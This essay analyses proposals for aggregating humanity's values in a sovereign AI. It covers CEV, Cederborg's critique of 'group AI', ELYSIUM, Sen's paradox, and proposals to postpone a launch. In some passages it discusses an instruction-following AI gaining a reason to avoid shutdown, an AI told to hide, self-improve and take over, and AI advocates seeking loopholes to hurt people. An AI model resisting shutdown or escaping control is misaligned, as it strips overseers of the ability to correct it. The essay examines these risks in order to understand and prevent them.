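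Arbital describes a check that might catch a result this bad, though it was meant to guard against a callous majority that would let people abuse artificial minds. The proposed AI would extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let these extrapolated versions vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out whatever parts of people's decision-making would show no concern for others if given unchecked power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down.

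A person who wants everyone else tormented would presumably be left out of the second attempt. But the contributors' wishes also have to be combined, with weights that depend on how much each of them contributed. If their parliament used the same baseline, one fanatic among them could bargain over the check itself. Even with the check as a second line of defence, the project would still need an aggregation rule that works. Cederborg instead proposes giving each person real influence over which wishes about that person the AI adopts.

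### The person who wants only one thing

An AI could skip the bargaining and add up how much everyone values each option, but the builders would first have to choose a common scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say is to rescale each person's numbers so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

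Cederborg's test case is Bob, who wants only to have a particular successor AI built as soon as possible and given complete control. He considers every other option equally worthless. Most people aren't like this. If Steve's ideal world contains large numbers of people leading pleasant lives, he would be almost as happy with a world where some of those people, or their circumstances, were slightly different. So he would rate a great many options close to the best and, for similar reasons, a great many close to the worst.

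Variance normalisation gives Bob enormous power. (The following derivation is the author's; Cederborg makes the argument in words.) Let there be *n* options, and let Bob value his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. His average is 1/*n*, and his standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is √(*n* − 1)/*n*. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives his favourite a score of

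(1 − 1/*n*) ÷ (√(*n* − 1)/*n*) = √(*n* − 1)

and puts everything else just below zero. A person who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half gives them scores of about +1 and −1. If Bob gets his way, such a person can lose at most 2, while Bob gains about √*n*. He can therefore outvote roughly √*n*/2 people, even if his favourite is among the worst options for every one of them.

With 100 options, Bob beats about five people. To beat eight billion, he needs √*n* to exceed 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which takes more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg gets more than enough by imagining successor AIs in which every human has a delegate with anywhere from zero to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two people produces about 10⁴⁰ designs.

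Ordinary people may feel more strongly about rare catastrophes than in this simple picture. Suppose everyone except Bob finds one option in a million terrible and is indifferent among the rest, and Bob's favourite is one of the terrible ones. Each of them now loses about 1,000 if Bob wins. Bob needs about 6.4 × 10²⁵ options to outvote eight billion such people, which is still far fewer than 10⁴⁰ (author's calculation).

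The example's weak point is that Bob has to be almost perfectly indifferent to everything except his favourite. If his feelings about the other options typically vary by more than about one 16-billionth of the gap between them and his favourite, he cannot outvote humanity, however many options there are. It is hard to believe that anyone alive is that single-minded, and Cederborg himself calls Bob a highly unusual, pathological mind.

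The rule is meant to give people an equal say, but it gives more to the obsessed, even when they are less extreme than Bob. Someone whose other feelings vary by one part in a thousand counts for about 500 ordinary people, so 0.2% of the population could match everyone else if they had such preferences and wanted the same thing (author's calculations). Cederborg finds the same fault in two related methods, MD and MADAM.

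One problem is that Bob's score depends on options that nobody, including Bob, wants, so adding another billion useless designs makes his favourite stand out more. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes a general limit on methods that put people on a common scale and maximise the total. If such a method never passes over an option everyone would prefer, then unless it makes one party a dictator, its result will depend on irrelevant alternatives, and people will sometimes be able to gain by lying about their preferences. Perfect representation would rule out the lying, but irrelevant options would still affect the result.

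A project could restrict the list of options. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* discusses whether to normalise over only the options at hand or over all possible decisions, and in Bob's case that choice determines *n*. The method is fairly safe for one person with moral doubts who is choosing between a few actions, because the list is already short. For an AI that is choosing the future of the world, somebody would have to draw up the short list, which would give them a good deal of control over the result.

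### Allowing only changes that harm no one

The simplest protection against fanatics might be to let delegates vote only for what economists call Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Delegates then couldn't vote to have heretics tortured, because torture would make the heretics worse off.

Cederborg debated a version of this with Davidad, who wrote *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. Davidad proposed keeping a superintelligence in a box and taking from it only plans for bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, that come with a mathematical guarantee of a low probability of catastrophe. This would give people time to work on harder problems like CEV. To choose among plans fairly, he proposed a Nash bargain that starts from a random dictator.

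Cederborg objected that a tiny number of fanatics could dominate such a bargain. Davidad replied that the randomly chosen dictator could only select which Pareto improvement to make over a world without superintelligence, and so could not choose to hurt heretics.

Cederborg accepted that this was an important difference from parliamentary CEV, but he argued that it ruled out everything else as well. He described two men, Gregg and Jeff, who both believe that heretics must suffer but define heresy differently, so that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improves a person's life, even clean water, makes the world worse according to Gregg or Jeff. Leaving everyone's lives as they are doesn't satisfy them either, because both regard the existence of a powerful AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics as an evil in itself.

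Cederborg asked what would have happened if someone had built a "Gatekeeper AI" on definitions like these. The AI would have had no permitted action. Doing nothing is much better than running parliamentary CEV, but a gatekeeper that can't act can't protect anybody, and its builders would be tempted to loosen the definitions until it could.

The argument depends on Gregg and Jeff refusing every bribe, but most people who hate each other still trade. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between a fanatic and four heretics. The fanatic gains one unit of satisfaction for each unit he receives and loses one for each unit a heretic receives. Giving him 60 units and each heretic 10 is a Pareto improvement because everyone is better off. But the fanatic will reject any division that gives him less than half of the total, while an equal share is only 20 units (author's calculation).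 A rule that makes no one worse off therefore rewards spite when spiteful people will accept a deal that gives them a large enough share.

If no offer would win their consent, the rule permits nothing. Cederborg's claim requires only two such people among billions, so it is hard to dismiss. A project could exclude them, but once it decides whose objections don't count, it can no longer promise that the AI will harm no one by that person's own judgement. Ordinary economic policy can ignore such objections because nobody expects a tax reform to satisfy a man who wants his neighbours in hell.

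Sometimes the rule does permit actions, and they are awful. Cederborg describes a group in which only two people's wishes count. Bob considers half of humanity heretics and wants them hurt. (He is not the single-minded Bob.) Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. In Cederborg's example, the AI makes life three units better for every believer and one unit worse for every heretic. Bob approves, and so does Dave, because the average rises by one unit. The heretics lose out because the rule protects only those whose wishes it counts.

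### Making more of yourself

Cederborg's examples take the list of people as given, but Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, described a way to tamper with it. In his example, a villain named Dr. Evil learns that a rival project will start CEV in a week. He can't catch up, but he can scan his brain and run it as software. CEV gives every human equal weight and presumably counts an uploaded human as human, so he decides to make a trillion copies of himself. The world's eight billion other people would then have about 0.8% of the total weight between them (author's calculation).

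He doesn't have room to store a trillion separate minds, but identical copies compress into little more space than one. To stop the AI from treating them all as the same person, he gives each copy a small experience of its own before adding it to the archive. The copies still share nearly all their information, so they fit.

Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method for moral theories, replacing a theory with two identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies divide its probability between them. CEV instead gives every new person a full share, so copying a person adds influence. A project could make Dr. Evil's copies split his single share, but it would then have to decide when a copy has become a different person. Fifty years of living apart should probably be enough, but a few seconds shouldn't.

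Readers of Dai's story suggested giving less weight to minds that resemble others. That would deal with the archive, but it would also give people with common outlooks less of a vote than eccentrics. Others considered weighting minds by how much computing time they use, which would favour whoever can afford the most computers. The project could also count only people who were alive before some date, such as the year 2000. A comment in the same discussion questioned whether that would be fair, since the population in 2000 already reflected which groups had the most children over the previous century. It isn't obvious how early the date would have to be to exclude every unfair gain in numbers.

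A cut-off date would still stop this trick, and an arbitrary date that everyone accepts in advance may be good enough. But the builders would have to think of it before launch, and Dr. Evil also has cruder methods. Another reader pointed out that he could raise his share by killing people who disagree with him.

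## The case against any AI that takes its goal from a group

Most of the repairs discussed so far replace one rule for combining wishes with another. Cederborg thinks the choice of rule isn't the main problem. He argues that nobody should launch any "group AI", his term for any AI that one could describe as doing what a group wants. The term covers every version of CEV, along with simpler schemes such as the majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once proposed in a tweet.

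### The view from one person among billions

Cederborg takes the viewpoint of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. His argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* has roughly five steps:

1. A sovereign AI much cleverer than people will find a way to give Steve whatever it wants for him, even while it pursues goals for billions of others.
2. Steve's fate therefore depends mainly on which wishes about him the AI adopts.
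3. If the AI takes its goal from billions of people, Steve has almost no influence over which wishes about him it adopts.
4. Some of those people want to hurt others, and Steve has no reason to expect the combined result to favour helping him over hurting him.
5. Launching the AI is therefore a bad bet for Steve and, since he could be nearly anyone, for nearly everyone.

This applies even if Steve isn't selfish. If he cares only about his children, an AI with the goal of hurting him can do so by harming them. Cederborg exempts a few people. Someone who hates humanity might welcome the launch, and someone who wants any powerful AI running as soon as possible wouldn't care about the danger.

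The third step is clearly true of a majority vote, where Steve casts one of eight billion ballots on his own future. It is less clear for a rule that lets people concentrate their influence. Suppose everyone gets an equal amount of influence to divide among the things they care about. If Steve uses all of his on his own future, and eight billion other people each use one eight-billionth of theirs to oppose him, the two sides are equal (author's calculation). Most people would probably use less than that on a stranger, so Steve might do quite well. But he would have no influence left to use for his children, and two enemies who used all of theirs to hurt him would outweigh him.

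The fifth step also doesn't follow directly from the fourth. Not knowing whether an AI will help or hurt you doesn't by itself make it a bad bet. It is a bad bet only if hostile wishes have a good chance of determining what the AI does, or if the worst outcomes are so bad that even a small chance of them outweighs the likely benefits. Parliamentary CEV gives hostile people an advantage, but an AI built on another rule might mostly act on the mild goodwill that people feel towards strangers. Cederborg's argument is stronger on Steve's lack of protection than on how likely he is to need it.

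### Why there is no correct rule to discover

Cederborg argues that humanity has no will for an AI to misunderstand until somebody chooses a rule for settling disagreements, including disagreements about how to settle disagreements. Different rules give the same eight billion people different "group wills", such as whatever 51% of people want or whatever a few fanatics want, and neither of these is the real will of humanity. A supporter of CEV might reply that an AI which tormented individuals would have misunderstood what humanity wants, but on Cederborg's view that depends on which rule was chosen.

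Extrapolating one person has two advantages over extrapolating a group. If engineers do it badly, that person can object. They also have a natural starting point, because a procedure that changes nothing gives them the person as he is. The same procedure applied to eight billion people leaves their disagreements unresolved.

Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and would prefer that none of his cells survive. An AI that does what Gregg wants will kill them all, and this wouldn't mean it had misunderstood him. Gregg and his cells both benefit from a seat belt, but their interests don't always coincide. In the same way, Cederborg says, an AI could correctly do what a group wants and be terrible for the people in it.

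The analogy goes too far in one respect, because any group's will is made out of its members' wishes, while Gregg's wishes aren't made out of his cells' wishes. A rule that respects unanimity, for instance, won't choose an outcome when every member prefers some other available one. Individuals can have conflicting wishes too. Someone who wants to drink and also wants to stop needs some way of settling the conflict, though there is still one person who can later say whether the result was good.

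The lack of a correct rule for combining values does not make all rules equally good. People can still compare them by how they treat individuals, as Cederborg does. A commenter on his post was more sceptical, arguing that resolving other people's disagreements requires value judgements, so whoever picks the rule is really aligning the AI with their own idea of what is good. This objection also applies to Cederborg's proposals. Showing that the AI faithfully carries out humanity's will is therefore not enough to justify a launch, and the builders would also have to defend their rule on moral grounds.

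### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg's condition for a launch is that the AI give each person meaningful influence over which wishes about that person it adopts. This is control over preferences about oneself, which he abbreviates to SPADI. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he gives a sample rule that a project could add to parliamentary CEV. The AI counts a wish about Steve only if

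- the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or
- Steve would approve of the AI counting it.

The same rule applies to everyone else whose wishes the AI consults, so Steve gets no special treatment.

In the parliament of five described earlier, the fanatic's wish to torment the other four fails both tests. The AI ignores it, so his delegate can't threaten to vote for it, and the other four have no reason to make concessions to him. Cederborg uses this to show that the flaw in parliamentary CEV is avoidable, since a project can include cruel people without giving them power over their victims.

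The first test may let in more than Cederborg intends. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls is sincerely concerned for their well-being, as he understands it. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of his terms would rule out the maximum punishment, and it probably would, but milder meddling could still pass, such as a whole town's wish that Steve give up drinking and find God. A wish has to pass only one of the tests, so the AI would count this one even if Steve objected. A project could require the affected person's approval in every case, but then the AI would have to work out what a baby would approve of before acting on the parents' hopes for it.

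The rule also doesn't protect minds that don't exist yet. Suppose a sadist wants the AI to create a trillion new minds and torture them, because he enjoys the idea. His wish isn't about Steve or any other living person, so the sample rule doesn't exclude it. If Steve is horrified by suffering, his delegate will still make concessions to prevent it, and the sadist regains his bargaining advantage. The project would have to protect every mind the AI might create, as well as the people it started with.

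Cederborg says that his condition is necessary but not sufficient. He thinks nobody should launch an AI that gives people no control over preferences about themselves, but an AI that meets this condition might still be catastrophic for some other reason. He compares his work to showing that there is a landmine at a particular spot, which is much easier than showing that a whole path is safe.

### The man who cracks his knuckles

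Cederborg also claims that no group AI can meet the condition and offers a small example as proof. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to remain the sort of person who likes it. The billions of other people in his group want him to stop being that sort of person. The AI can change him without any side effects.

The people in the example agree about everything else, including how to divide resources. They also agree that everyone feels equally strongly about Dave's knuckles and that the group's will is to stop the cracking. Nobody has a view on personal autonomy or on whether it is good to do what the group wants.

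An AI must either change Dave or leave him alone. If it leaves him alone, it isn't doing what this group wants, so it isn't a group AI. If it changes him, it has acted on a wish about him that he had no control over, so it fails the condition. Therefore no AI can be a group AI and also meet the condition.

The proof is valid if one accepts the definitions. The example is strange, but the condition is supposed to protect people in every case, so one failure is enough. Still, the example is weak evidence of how a group AI would treat real people. Most real people do have views about autonomy, and an AI that did what they wanted might well leave Dave alone.

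Cederborg accepts this. He points out that if everybody wanted only cheesecake, a group AI would act just like an AI built to maximise cheesecake, but they would still be different designs. Likewise, a group AI might leave Dave alone, but only because other people valued his autonomy, and he would have no protection if they stopped.

The definitions are more of a problem. Dave has some influence in the example, since the AI gives his wish as much weight as anyone else's. Cederborg says Dave has no meaningful influence because he loses, which makes meaningful influence look much like a veto. But Cederborg's own sample rule doesn't give Dave a veto. If everyone else wants Dave to stop because they think he is ruining his joints, their wishes express concern for his well-being, so the AI counts them and Dave can still lose. By the standard of the knuckle-cracking case, the sample rule then fails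 the condition it is supposed to satisfy.

The term "group AI" has a similar difficulty. An AI could follow CEV in everything except changes to a person's own body and character, which would require that person's consent. Many people would say that this AI does what humanity wants, with one exception. By Cederborg's definition, that exception means it isn't a group AI. His conclusion therefore rules out less than "never launch a group AI" suggests. A supporter of CEV could accept such a guarantee and keep almost everything else, although Yudkowsky would have to give up his refusal to build rights into the starting design.

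### Whether CEV would add the protection by itself

Yudkowsky expected humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a bill of rights. If he was right, people might get control over preferences about themselves without any special rule, and probably in a better form than a programmer would have written. But the AI has to combine everyone's wishes before it can find out that they want such a right. In parliamentary CEV, the fanatics would already have their bargaining advantage when the delegates discussed the right. Cederborg therefore wants the protection in the starting procedure. People who don't want it could still waive it, since the sample rule lets them approve of wishes about themselves.

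Vladimir Nesov made a different objection in an online exchange with Cederborg. He thinks of CEV as the right answer, whatever that turns out to be, to the question of what an AI should aim for, and of the published versions as provisional attempts at that answer. If one of them would be terrible to aim for, then it isn't a properly constructed CEV. He also thinks nobody should optimise strongly for a formula in which people can still find such flaws. An AI should keep improving its formulation of the goal, and never pursue the goal harder than the quality of that formulation justifies.

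Cederborg replied that this way of talking could protect any idea from criticism. Suppose Bob wants to build an AI that reduces suffering. However Bob defines suffering, the AI would have a reason to kill everyone, since the dead don't suffer. Bob could still blame each bad result on his latest definition and never admit that the idea itself was wrong. Cederborg thinks CEV also has a flaw that no change of definition would fix. He added that the description of CEV Nesov had linked to was of parliamentary CEV, so that was hardly an obscure version to criticize.

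Nesov didn't accept that CEV necessarily puts the group first, because people's combined wishes could be for different things in different places, with each person having more influence close to home. He also thought that if every version of CEV had a catastrophic flaw, this would be some sort of argument that no target was worth optimising for. Cederborg couldn't see why, since rejecting one target doesn't mean rejecting them all.

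Nesov's advice makes sense for a project that can keep revising its ideas. It is less useful at launch, when the AI starts acting on a particular formulation or a particular procedure for improving it. If "CEV" just means the right answer, an engineer can't follow the instruction "launch CEV". Despite their disagreement, neither man wants anyone to launch the version that exists on paper.

### When one person's wishes are about another

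The sample rule requires the AI to decide whether a wish is about Steve, but almost any wish is partly about other people. Suppose Anna wants to live in a town where nobody cracks their knuckles. She has never heard of Dave, who cracks his, but granting her wish in his town would harm him. The AI could ignore every wish that would affect Dave, but it would then also ignore wishes for a quiet street or a new railway. If it ignores only wishes that mention him, people who hate him can get what they want by directing their wishes at everyone like him.

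Even when it's clear whose business something is, personal rights can clash with what everybody wants. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from a familiar complaint about majority rule. If you would rather have pink walls than white ones, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would like your walls to be white. Sen asks whether a rule for ranking social outcomes can guarantee even a very small amount of this freedom. He wants the rule to do three things:

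- It works for any set of individual preferences.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes over which their own preference decides the ranking.

Sen proves that no rule can do all three without sometimes going round in a circle. His example, which Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells, involves two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Their preferences are as follows:

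| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd should be free to decide whether he reads the book, and he wants to, so "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". Prude should have the same freedom and would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" must rank above "Prude reads it". But both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" must rank above "Lewd reads it". Each outcome ranks below one of the others, so society has no best choice.

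Cederborg says that his condition can't lead to contradictions of this kind, because it gives people influence over which wishes the AI adopts and doesn't promise them any particular outcome. Under the sample rule, the AI ignores each man's wish about what the other reads, assuming that neither wish expresses concern for the other man. Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd reads it. There is no circle, as Cederborg says, but both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead (author's working).

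Prude and Lewd might be able to fix this with a trade. Prude would accept Lewd's wish about him if this kept the book away from Lewd, and Lewd would gladly give up the book to make Prude read it. The sample rule could allow this if people can approve of wishes as part of a package. Otherwise, an AI that protects individuals will sometimes refuse to do something that everyone wants. This seems tolerable when the shared preference comes from wanting to run each other's lives, but a project would have to accept it openly.

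Another way out is to limit the rights. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, consider letting a person decide a matter only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. In the book example, Lewd's choice to read gives Prude his worst outcome instead of his best, and Prude's choice not to read does the same to Lewd. If these count as strong externalities, neither man gets to decide. That removes the circle, but it would protect Steve poorly, because he would lose his rights whenever others minded very much what he did, and those are the people he most needs protection from.

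### Giving everyone a separate world

An AI could keep people apart instead of deciding which of their wishes about each other count. Yampolskiy (2019) treats combining everyone's values as a separate step in building an AI for many people, and suggests avoiding that step by giving each person a simulated universe. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) similarly suggests giving each person an AI advocate that works out their extrapolated wishes and builds them a private utopia. People could also pool their resources and live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon.

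Giving each person a separate utopia looks much safer than parliamentary CEV, since nobody needs to agree about how anyone else should live. Cederborg objected that it would create billions of clever AIs, some of which would try to hurt people outside their own utopias. His example assumes that the AI enforces every rule perfectly. Bob doesn't want anyone to suffer, but it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's AI advocate looks for a way to punish him.

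The rules forbid the advocate to torture any mind it creates, and every such mind must enthusiastically consent to its creation. The advocate therefore creates "OldSteve", the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He also suffers horribly, but the causes are internal to his own mind, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified by his suffering. The advocate can then make many more copies with slight variations without breaking a rule.

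Roko answered that AI-assisted negotiations could produce the baseline rules, and that people who live far apart need little policing. He also proposed a "cosmic block" that would stop Bob's advocate from even knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that to hide Steve from people who had known him, the AI would have to delete their memories of him, including every conversation in which his name came up. This would make it harder to extrapolate those people correctly, and a clever advocate might still infer Steve's existence from his effects on the world. Roko himself pointed out that an advocate that can't target Steve might create new people and mistreat them as much as the rules allow.

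Some people would also care about what happens in other people's utopias. Roko suggested letting anyone stop an activity by giving up as many resources as the activity uses, with both sides losing what they put in. He thought this would discourage people from trying to destroy the whole system over one thing they hated. Cederborg imagined a population with equal shares of resources, 55% of whom need very little and dislike the rest. If there were 100 people with one share each (a number chosen here for illustration), the majority could give up 45 shares to wipe out the minority's 45 and live on the remaining 10. Roko replied that a majority so determined would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM, and that the system would have to forbid threats. But the majority in this example doesn't threaten anyone, because it only spends resources it has no other use for.

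Cederborg thinks ELYSIUM makes the same mistake as someone who builds an AI that wants to escape and then tries to design a box to hold it. The designers would have to close every loophole that a cleverer mind could find. He would rather stop the advocates from adopting hostile wishes, so that they have no reason to look for loopholes. His approach also depends on human-written rules, and an AI could misapply "about Steve" or "concern for his well-being". Even so, it seems less dangerous than trying to restrain an AI that wants to hurt Steve.

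Roko thinks influence over the preferences of a single AI would cause more conflict than control over separate places. He admits that some people have wishes about the whole universe, but he thinks these matter less to most people than having their own volcano lair. A project could give people separate places and also apply the sample rule to every advocate. In Cederborg's example, Bob's advocate would then ignore the supposed duty to punish Steve, unless it counted the punishment as for Steve's own good.

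Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries» Sequence* takes a more theoretical approach to separating people. Critch argues that the foundations of game theory lack the concept of a boundary, and he connects this to gaps in some approaches to AI alignment. A boundary is roughly whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a person's skin or a garden fence. Nesov suggested that boundaries could reconcile CEV with individuals' interests. Each person's values would have more influence inside that person's own boundary, as they already do in a private home.

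Cederborg worries that, as with ELYSIUM, a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find a way to do it without crossing a boundary. Keeping people in separate places doesn't necessarily protect them either. He describes a punishment that parliamentary CEV could inflict, in which the AI makes a separate place for each heretic and designs it to hurt that particular person. A boundary would protect Steve from this only if he had a say in what the AI wanted for him on his side of it.

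## The case for postponing until there is reflection, proof and consent

Someone can accept everything Cederborg says about group AI and still not want to rule one out forever. With another fifty years of work, people might find a better way to combine wishes, or a convincing reason to give up. Most people who would postpone a launch think this way. They disagree about what has to happen before the wait ends, and a few think it should never end.

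### Keeping the AI under instructions

Charbel-Raphaël, an AI safety researcher, takes the strictest position. In an online exchange with Cederborg, he wrote that nobody should create a sovereign AI, because such a goal-directed agent will always be too dangerous. He would prefer something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with researchers using powerful AI systems in secure labs and nobody deploying them in the economy. Because no project could ever meet his standard, it is easier to apply than the others. Nobody has to judge whether a proposed goal is good enough, though somebody would still have to decide which systems count as sovereign. His proposal is also very different from current practice, in which AI companies sell their systems to businesses and the public.

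Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, would build an AI that follows instructions and decide later whether to build a sovereign. His main reason, given in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* and later discussions, is that people can correct instructions. If the AI misreads an order, its user can give it another one, whereas an AI with values of its own will pursue them whether or not its makers chose well. Herd expects developers to take this route anyway, because they will want an AI that does what they tell it and can cite safety to justify building one.

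He has since become less sure that it will be easy. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he calls instruction-following the main target developers already aim for, and wants people to look for its failure points before anyone relies on it. He described one such point to Cederborg. The AI has to put new instructions ahead of old ones, or it might refuse to listen until it had finished the old job. But an AI whose top priority is to receive new instructions has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it would receive none once shut down.

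Under Herd's plan, the people who give the AI its instructions decide when to stop waiting, so if there is only one such group, the length of the wait depends on its patience. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers what happens if there are many such groups because nobody uses their AI to stop others from getting one. Herd thinks that AIs capable of improving themselves would then probably keep spreading, and that sooner or later somebody might tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd also thinks people who saw this coming might be tempted to launch a sovereign as their best remaining chance.

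A limited AI doesn't by itself keep anyone from launching a sovereign. Cederborg made this point to Herd when Herd suggested that instruction-following made the study of group AI unnecessary. Arbital's recommended route to CEV also begins with a limited AI, so Herd's proposal could be the first stage of that project rather than a replacement for it.

### A long reflection

Some philosophers would use the delay to work out what the future should be like. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's whole future, describes three stages. People first reduce those risks to a low level and keep them there. They then spend as long as they need thinking about which kind of future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection. They start building that future only after the reflection is finished.

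Ord argues that people need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal, though not a complete answer, before each step that could fix a large part of the future. Launching a sovereign AI is one of the clearest examples of such a step, so Ord's standard would forbid a launch until people had a fairly settled view of what they wanted from it.

He doesn't say who would decide when the reflection is finished. He also accepts that people might never converge, in which case they should look for the future that best reconciles their remaining views. That is a sensible fallback, but it needs a rule for aggregating those views, and parliamentary CEV was an attempt to provide one. A long reflection would give people more time to find a good rule, but they would still need one unless they ended up agreeing.

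The long reflection resembles CEV, except that living people do the reflecting and no machine has to predict the result. They can see the arguments that change their minds, and they can object if the process goes wrong. But propaganda and fashion can sway them, and later generations will finish the process. If it lasts for centuries, its conclusions might reflect whichever groups controlled the schools and the media along the way.

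The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that many small choices by ordinary people add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing irreversible change would therefore mean preventing much ordinary change, which would require very strong global regulation. It is hard to see how anyone could reflect freely under such a regime, or what would make its rulers give up their power when the reflection ended.

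This objection is strong against a ban on irreversible change in general, but much weaker against a ban on one kind. To stop people from launching sovereign AIs, a government would have to inspect data centres, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone how many children to have or where to live. Values would keep drifting in the meantime, as they always have, but that might be acceptable if the alternative is having a machine lock them in.

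William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives a looser version. He treats the long reflection as an ideal to approach, and wants a world that keeps its options open, where people try out many ways of living and better moral ideas win people over by argument. He acknowledges the paradox that preventing a society from locking in its values may require locking in some of its institutions, such as protections for free debate. People would have to choose those institutions before the reflection could inform their choice.

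Some people favor a still more modest version. They would first build a limited AI, use it to end the immediate danger, and then not rush to launch the more ambitious one. This requires no world government and no theory of when reflection is complete, but the people in charge would have to be patient when nobody is forcing them to be.

No government has adopted any of these versions as policy.

### Conditions for ending a prohibition

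Campaigners and AI developers have proposed conditions that are less philosophical. In October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, organised a public statement on superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain in force until there is

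- a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and
- "strong public buy-in".

More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, have signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, says it isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition is met, which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, or how to measure buy-in. It is also unclear what the statement would prohibit. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The accompanying text reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes companies that aim to "significantly outperform all humans on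 essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a higher bar and would apply later.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of the Americans surveyed thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to get there first. The 64% figure is better evidence that the public supports waiting, but it doesn't measure whether people would accept a launch after scientists had agreed.

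A prohibition would also need enforcing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for this purpose. Members would not build superintelligence or allow activities that materially advance towards it. They would also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty.

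The treaty mainly limits training, the process that produces a new AI model. Members would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, and would have to approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an advanced AI chip), which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

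The treaty would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If research continued at that pace, a permitted run after four years would achieve what takes about 81 times as many operations today (author's calculation), and the limit would gradually lose its effect.

Members might lift the restrictions once several conditions held:

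- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- There are strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project exists and is developing AI with due caution.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment or for preventing a few people from gaining too much power. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and presumably judge whether the conditions had been met, though the drafters leave the details open. They expect a halt might last decades. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with small steps to build confidence between countries.

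The treaty's conditions can be met only if someone does research during the halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing AI development but rejects the view that safety researchers should give up nearly all technical work to campaign for a slowdown. If they did, a prohibition with these conditions would have no way to end.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, though its call doesn't bind its rivals. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. How demanding a safety case is depends on who has to accept it, so it matters a great deal whether that is the company or an outside regulator.

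Charbel-Raphaël, in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, argues that published standards take no sacrifice to announce and are weak evidence that a company will stop when stopping hurts it. He wants at least a symbolic pause, because it would require some sacrifice and set a precedent. He describes the one OpenAI has made so far as very minimal. It seems fair to judge any of the standards in this section by whether a company will follow it when doing so requires a sacrifice, and apart from such small pauses, none has yet been tested in this way.

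The Statement, the treaty and OpenAI's proposal all deal with powerful AI in general, and none includes a condition about how an AI combines people's wishes. A project that could install parliamentary CEV perfectly, and had the track record to prove it, could meet all four of the treaty's suggested conditions and then hand the future to the fanatics. The Statement's first condition is harder to interpret. Read literally, "controllably" might permanently exclude every sovereign AI, since people can't count on correcting one after launch. If the word only means that the AI does what its designers intended, parliamentary CEV would meet the condition. The public could still refuse its buy-in, but only if somebody had noticed the flaw and explained it.

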